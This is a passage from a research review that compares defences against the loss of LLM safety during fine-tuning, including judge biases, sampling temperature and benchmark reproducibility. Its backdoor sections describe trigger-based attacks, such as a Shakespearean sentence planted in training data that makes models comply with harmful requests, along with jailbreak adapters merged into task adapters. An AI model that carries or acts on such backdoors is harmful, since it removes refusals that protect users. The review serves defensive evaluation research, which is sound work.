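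Across GSM8K and Science10k, Safe LoRA's most accurate checkpoint was clearly safer than LoRA's in four of the eight comparisons and clearly less safe in two, both on Science10k. In the other two, the difference was within chance. For Qwen-8B on Science10k, Safe LoRA gave 9.7% harmful answers, compared with 5.7% for LoRA. Its accuracy was also lower, at 75.9% compared with 77.7%, though that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

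A projection meant to restore safety shouldn't make a model more harmful, but the two checkpoints in each row of the table may come from different epochs or adapter settings. Harmfulness changed a lot from epoch to epoch, so Safe LoRA may have been applied to a more harmful checkpoint than the one chosen for plain LoRA. Scores for the same checkpoint before and after projection would settle this, but the table doesn't include them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also don't state a threshold or say how many layers they projected, and other groups found that these choices can matter as much as the method.

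The "safest" column also has an unfair advantage because it shows the lowest harmful score among many checkpoints, and the same prompts were used to select the checkpoint and to report its score. If 20 checkpoints all had a true rate of 5% and independent errors, the lowest score would typically be almost one percentage point too low. LoRA has no matching column for its safest checkpoint, so comparing the most accurate checkpoints is fairer.

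The accuracy gains also call for some caution because, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge, answers that didn't follow the expected format could count as wrong. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-8B scored 23.7% on Science10k, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-way questions, so part of the rise to 77.7% must come from learning the format. A method that keeps the format but little else would still appear to retain much of the task.

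### One-word answers and the judge

Models trained on ARC and BoolQ often gave one-word replies to harmful prompts. Llama Guard wrongly flagged some of these replies as unsafe, which also affects the results in the table. For example, a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked the reply unsafe.

This explains at least part of the strangest result in the table. Llama Guard flagged 48.7% of Qwen-4B's replies after the model was trained on ARC, compared with 5.8% for Safe LoRA. A single-letter answer can't help anyone commit a crime, so the 43-point gap can't all be a gain in safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured the replies' perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, as a sign of incoherence. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict. Among the Qwen-4B checkpoints, Llama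 Guard flagged more replies from those with higher perplexity.

Safe LoRA reduced this incoherence, presumably by moving the model back towards writing in sentences. The judge's errors therefore favour repairs that remove much of the update. They would count against a constraint that lets the model fully learn to answer with one letter, even if that model never gives a criminal a useful answer. A hard projector such as GuardSpace's might avoid the problem, because it preserves the original replies to harmful prompts similar to those in its probe set.

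A judge that checks only whether a reply helps the user would probably bias the results in the opposite direction. It would count a single-letter reply as safe, so plain LoRA and the least restrictive constraints would look safe only because the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

Many of the designers' tests use SST-2 and AGNEWS, which also call for very short answers. The problem may be smaller there, because most of those tests mixed in harmful examples with full-length answers, which keep the model writing full sentences. In the AsFT paper's AGNEWS run without harmful examples, plain LoRA had the same harmful score as the untouched model, so there is no sign that the judge in that run raised many false alarms.

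Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity next to safety scores. They also suggest rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task. For instance, the prompts could become multiple-choice questions, since a model trained to answer with letters could still choose the letter of a harmful answer.

### Refusing and being harmless

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared their two judges on models trained on Alpaca, where one-word answers are less of a problem. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while the second judge, a Mistral model supplied with SORRY-Bench, checks whether the answer does what the user asked. The share of answers that complied was generally higher than the share that was harmful, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with general, safe information.

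The two scores agreed better for larger models than for Llama-1B, where they often moved in opposite directions.

The choice between these scores could favour methods that train on refusals, such as SafeMERGE among the repairs and Lisa among the training-time defences. If their safety examples are mostly refusals, these methods should do best when the judge rewards refusing. If the examples contain helpful but safe answers, a compliance judge may count some of those answers as failures. Methods that only limit or remove weight changes don't have this advantage, whether they are repairs or training-time defences. The choice of score could also affect Antidote, because a pruned model that writes nonsense fails a search for refusal phrases but may pass a test for harmful content.

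### The choice of prompts

The choice of test prompts can change the conclusion even when the judge stays the same. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was much less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on a set of 500 BeaverTails prompts selected for clearly harmful intent. Someone who tested only on SORRY-Bench would see no loss of safety for a defence to prevent.

The combined score hides this difference and gives the most weight to BeaverTails, which supplies 1,200 of the 1,840 prompts. Another 440 come from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest, which also contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to select the 500 prompts with harmful intent, and its labels matched theirs on 78 of the 100 they checked.

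That weighting could favour Antidote and Lisa, which often use BeaverTails examples, over Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, which use no prompts. Any such advantage would reflect the individual methods more than whether they are constraints or repairs, but comparing only one method from each family can't separate these effects.

Scores are also hard to interpret when benign fine-tuning makes a model safer, as it did for Qwen-4B on GSM8K. A constraint that perfectly preserved the model's original behaviour, or a repair that removed the whole update, would score 27.0 and look like a failure. Safe LoRA scored 6.9, so it did not simply delete the adapter here.

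### Sampling temperature

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to the fine-tuning or testing procedure, such as a different sampling temperature, can substantially change safety scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite this in their 2026 evaluation as a reason to understand the measurements before judging any defence. Three of the four researchers on the 2025 paper also worked on the 2026 evaluation, so the two papers aren't independent.

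Temperature, T, controls how often a model picks a less likely token. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, it chooses that token with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). As T approaches zero, it always takes the most likely token. At T = 1, it samples from the probabilities it learned in training.

Two defences that score the same at one sampling temperature (T) can score very differently at another. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and only two tokens are possible. One repaired or constrained model gives refusal a probability of 70% at T = 1, and another gives it 99%. At a temperature near zero, both always refuse and score 0% on harmfulness. At T = 0.5, the first complies 16% of the time and the second about 0.01%. At T = 1, the rates are 30% and 1%.

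Testing at low temperatures may hide an advantage of some training-time constraints. SafeGrad is designed to preserve the original model's whole probability distribution on its safety examples, and GuardSpace's projector, if exact, preserves that distribution on its probe prompts. Safe LoRA and Antidote have no step that protects a refusal's probability margin over the alternatives. However, a repair that removes nearly all of the fine-tuning update would also restore that margin, so the advantage is uncertain and needs testing at several temperatures.

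### A benchmark across the fine-tuning lifecycle

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reviewed attacks and defences before, during and after fine-tuning, then ran many of them on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Their tests include two training-time defences, Lisa and SaLoRA, and two repairs, Safe LoRA and Antidote. (This Li is not the Li who led the work on SaLoRA.)

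Li, Liu and colleagues tested Lisa on SST-2, with 200 harmful BeaverTails examples among the 2,000 used for fine-tuning. After 20 epochs, the harmful score was 88.5 to 90.0 with plain fine-tuning and 77.5 to 79.5 with Lisa. Lisa lowered the score by 9.0 to 12.5 points on the three models in their table, although they refer to five models and a smallest gain of 5.5 points.

One independent evaluation concluded that Lisa made the models safer without harming task performance, but the models hardly learned the task. Their accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative was between 52.8% and 55.4%. All three plainly fine-tuned models scored exactly 53.0%, as they would if each gave the same label to every review. In the AsFT and Antidote experiments, models reached well over 90% on SST-2. The evaluation therefore provides some evidence that Lisa reduces harm, but none about its effect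 on accuracy.

For SaLoRA they used 5,000 training examples, either all from Alpaca or with 250 harmful question–answer pairs from AdvBench among them. These are the attack success rates on 100 harmful prompts:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Alpaca, plain LoRA | Alpaca, SaLoRA | 5% harmful, plain LoRA | 5% harmful, SaLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18% | 5% | 1% | 96% | 84% |
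| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0% | 1% | 1% | 94% | 88% |

The benign runs are a weak test because plain LoRA did no measurable damage. In the runs with harmful data, SaLoRA prevented about 15% of the damage on Llama and 6% on Qwen, and the Qwen difference could be due to chance. These results support the earlier suspicion that SaLoRA works on benign data but fails once the data contains harmful answers. That would also explain why GuardSpace's designers couldn't reproduce its success. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who also used 5% harmful data, found that SaLoRA prevented 35% of the damage on a Llama model of the same size.

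Li, Liu and colleagues tested the repairs on a different problem, the *backdoor*, which is a hidden rule planted through training that makes a model misbehave when the input contains a certain trigger. In their main test, before any repair, trigger words always made the model give a review or news story the attacker's chosen label.

Safe LoRA eliminated the backdoor in one of six model-task combinations and left it almost fully effective in three. Antidote changed almost nothing on the Llama models. On Qwen, it weakened the backdoor by 37 and 55 points in two tasks, but accuracy, already around 50%, fell further.

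The triggers lie in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and neither repair edits that layer. These failures are therefore weak evidence about whether Safe LoRA or Antidote can restore refusals after ordinary fine-tuning. Lisa and the repairs were both tested on SST-2, but their scores can't be compared directly because Lisa's counts harmful answers, while the repairs' counts reviews with the attacker's label.

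### Two repairs against the same backdoor

A second set of experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues comes closer to the subject, because the backdoor removed refusals. In 20 of the 440 training examples, the attacker included a long Shakespearean sentence as a trigger. The model then tended to comply with harmful requests that began with the trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate on 50 prompts before and after the repair:

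| Model | Antidote, with trigger | Antidote, without trigger | Safe LoRA, with trigger | Safe LoRA, without trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1B, base | 94 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 96 → 100 |
| Llama-3B, base | 64 → 98 | 4 → 88 | 74 → 62 | 12 → 14 |
| Llama-3B, aligned | 84 → 44 | 0 → 0 | 80 → 70 | 0 → 2 |
| Qwen-4B, base | 70 → 70 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 36 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen-4B, aligned | 4 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

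Neither Antidote nor Safe LoRA is reliably better. On the aligned Llama model, Antidote blocked nearly half of the previously successful attacks, and Safe LoRA blocked only a few. On the Llama-3B base model, Antidote removed almost all refusals, including on prompts without the trigger, while Safe LoRA had little effect. Antidote helped weakly aligned models in its original evaluation, so weak alignment alone doesn't predict the loss of refusals.

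Each prompt in these tests accounts for two points of the rate, and the two repairs start from different rates even though the attack is nominally the same. Li, Liu and colleagues report no task accuracy for either repair here, so a lower rate could partly reflect a less capable model.

One evaluation applied Safe LoRA to a jailbreak adapter trained only on the feed-forward layers and then merged with an ordinary task adapter on the attention layers. Qwen refused at least 98% of the 99 test prompts before the merge and about 10% after it. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate by 3 percentage points with one kind of trigger and not at all with the other, while task accuracy rose slightly. The evaluators suggest that alignment mainly changes the attention layers, so the alignment direction gives little information about feed-forward weights. If so, Safe LoRA would look better in tests that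 adapt only the query and value matrices, as many published comparisons do.

Li, Liu and colleagues could compare constraints with repairs by applying Safe LoRA and Antidote to the plain LoRA models from the SaLoRA experiment. Those models had lost nearly all their refusals after training on 5% harmful data, leaving plenty of damage to repair. The repaired models' scores could then be compared directly with SaLoRA's on the same prompts.

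### SafeTuneBed and refusal phrases

*SafeTuneBed* presents a toolkit built because defences are rarely evaluated on the same test. Of the 24 recent methods it surveys, more than 60% used a combination of datasets that no other method had used.

Their experiments could have supplied the missing comparison. They list both Lisa and Safe LoRA among the defences tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, across seven fine-tuning tasks with 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data. But the written results cover only plain LoRA, Lisa and Vaccine, which acts before fine-tuning, and give no scores for Safe LoRA.

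Lisa's benefit again depended on the data. On Alpaca with 30% harmful examples, its average harmfulness was 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.53 for plain LoRA and 3.28 for Vaccine. On benign data, however, Lisa's attack success rate reached 39% on some tasks, while plain LoRA and Vaccine stayed between 12% and 25%. A provider whose customers mostly upload harmless data could make its models less safe by using Lisa.

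The written results measure usefulness with MMLU and MT-Bench, which test general ability, and don't give accuracy on the customer's fine-tuning tasks. They therefore can't show whether models trained with Lisa learned those tasks. In several other experiments, such models learned very little.

*SafeTuneBed* counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of 29 listed phrases. The list suits Llama-2, which often refuses with "I cannot fulfill your request", but it would miss some refusals from newer models. In the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the untouched Llama-3.1-8B answered one prompt with "I can't help with that request", which matches nothing on the list and would count as a successful attack. The list also includes "Hello!", so any answer containing that greeting counts as a refusal.

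Such differences may explain some large disagreements about models before fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues, who also searched for phrases, found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 74% of 50 AdvBench prompts before fine-tuning. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used a phrase search on all 520 prompts and reported an attack success rate of 2.7% for what appears to be the same model. The selection of 50 prompts is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

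Detecting refusals by matching a list of phrases tends to favour methods that leave the model refusing in its original wording, since researchers usually build these lists from the refusals of existing models. Heavy projection after training and a tight constraint during training would both do this. A defence that teaches the model new ways to decline could score worse without being less safe.

### How well published defences reproduced

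*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark that the same group developed from *SafeTuneBed*, tested 21 open models against nine attacks, most of which fine-tune the model. The defences tested all act before the customer's fine-tuning, so the results don't rank constraints against repairs, but they do show how well published claims hold up under a common set of strong attacks. The evaluation is not wholly independent, because one of its researchers, Stephen Casper, also led the work on LAT, one of the defences tested.

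For each attack and model, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different training settings. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). They kept the most harmful result from the trials in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The first tests covered five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using weights that the defences' designers released, which rules out errors in reimplementation. One of these, CRL, had an average score of 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. Another, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

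An independent evaluation tested seven defences on three models, using the default settings from the defences' original papers. With four of the seven (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD), average harmfulness after the attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, yet the attacks still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

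Some of these defences had been designed for weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried a milder one, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defences against it. Tuning Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A defence that looks useless in a rerun with default settings can therefore work well once tuned, at least on one model.

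The same problem affects reruns of Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, whose results varied widely between groups. A failed reproduction may mean the original claim was too broad, the new model needed different settings, or both. The strongest attacks in *TAMPERBENCH* are also harsher than those a fine-tuning service would normally face, because the service's customers upload data but don't choose every training setting. Tuning the defences made little difference against a full-strength LoRA attack, and every harmfulness score was 0.82 or higher.
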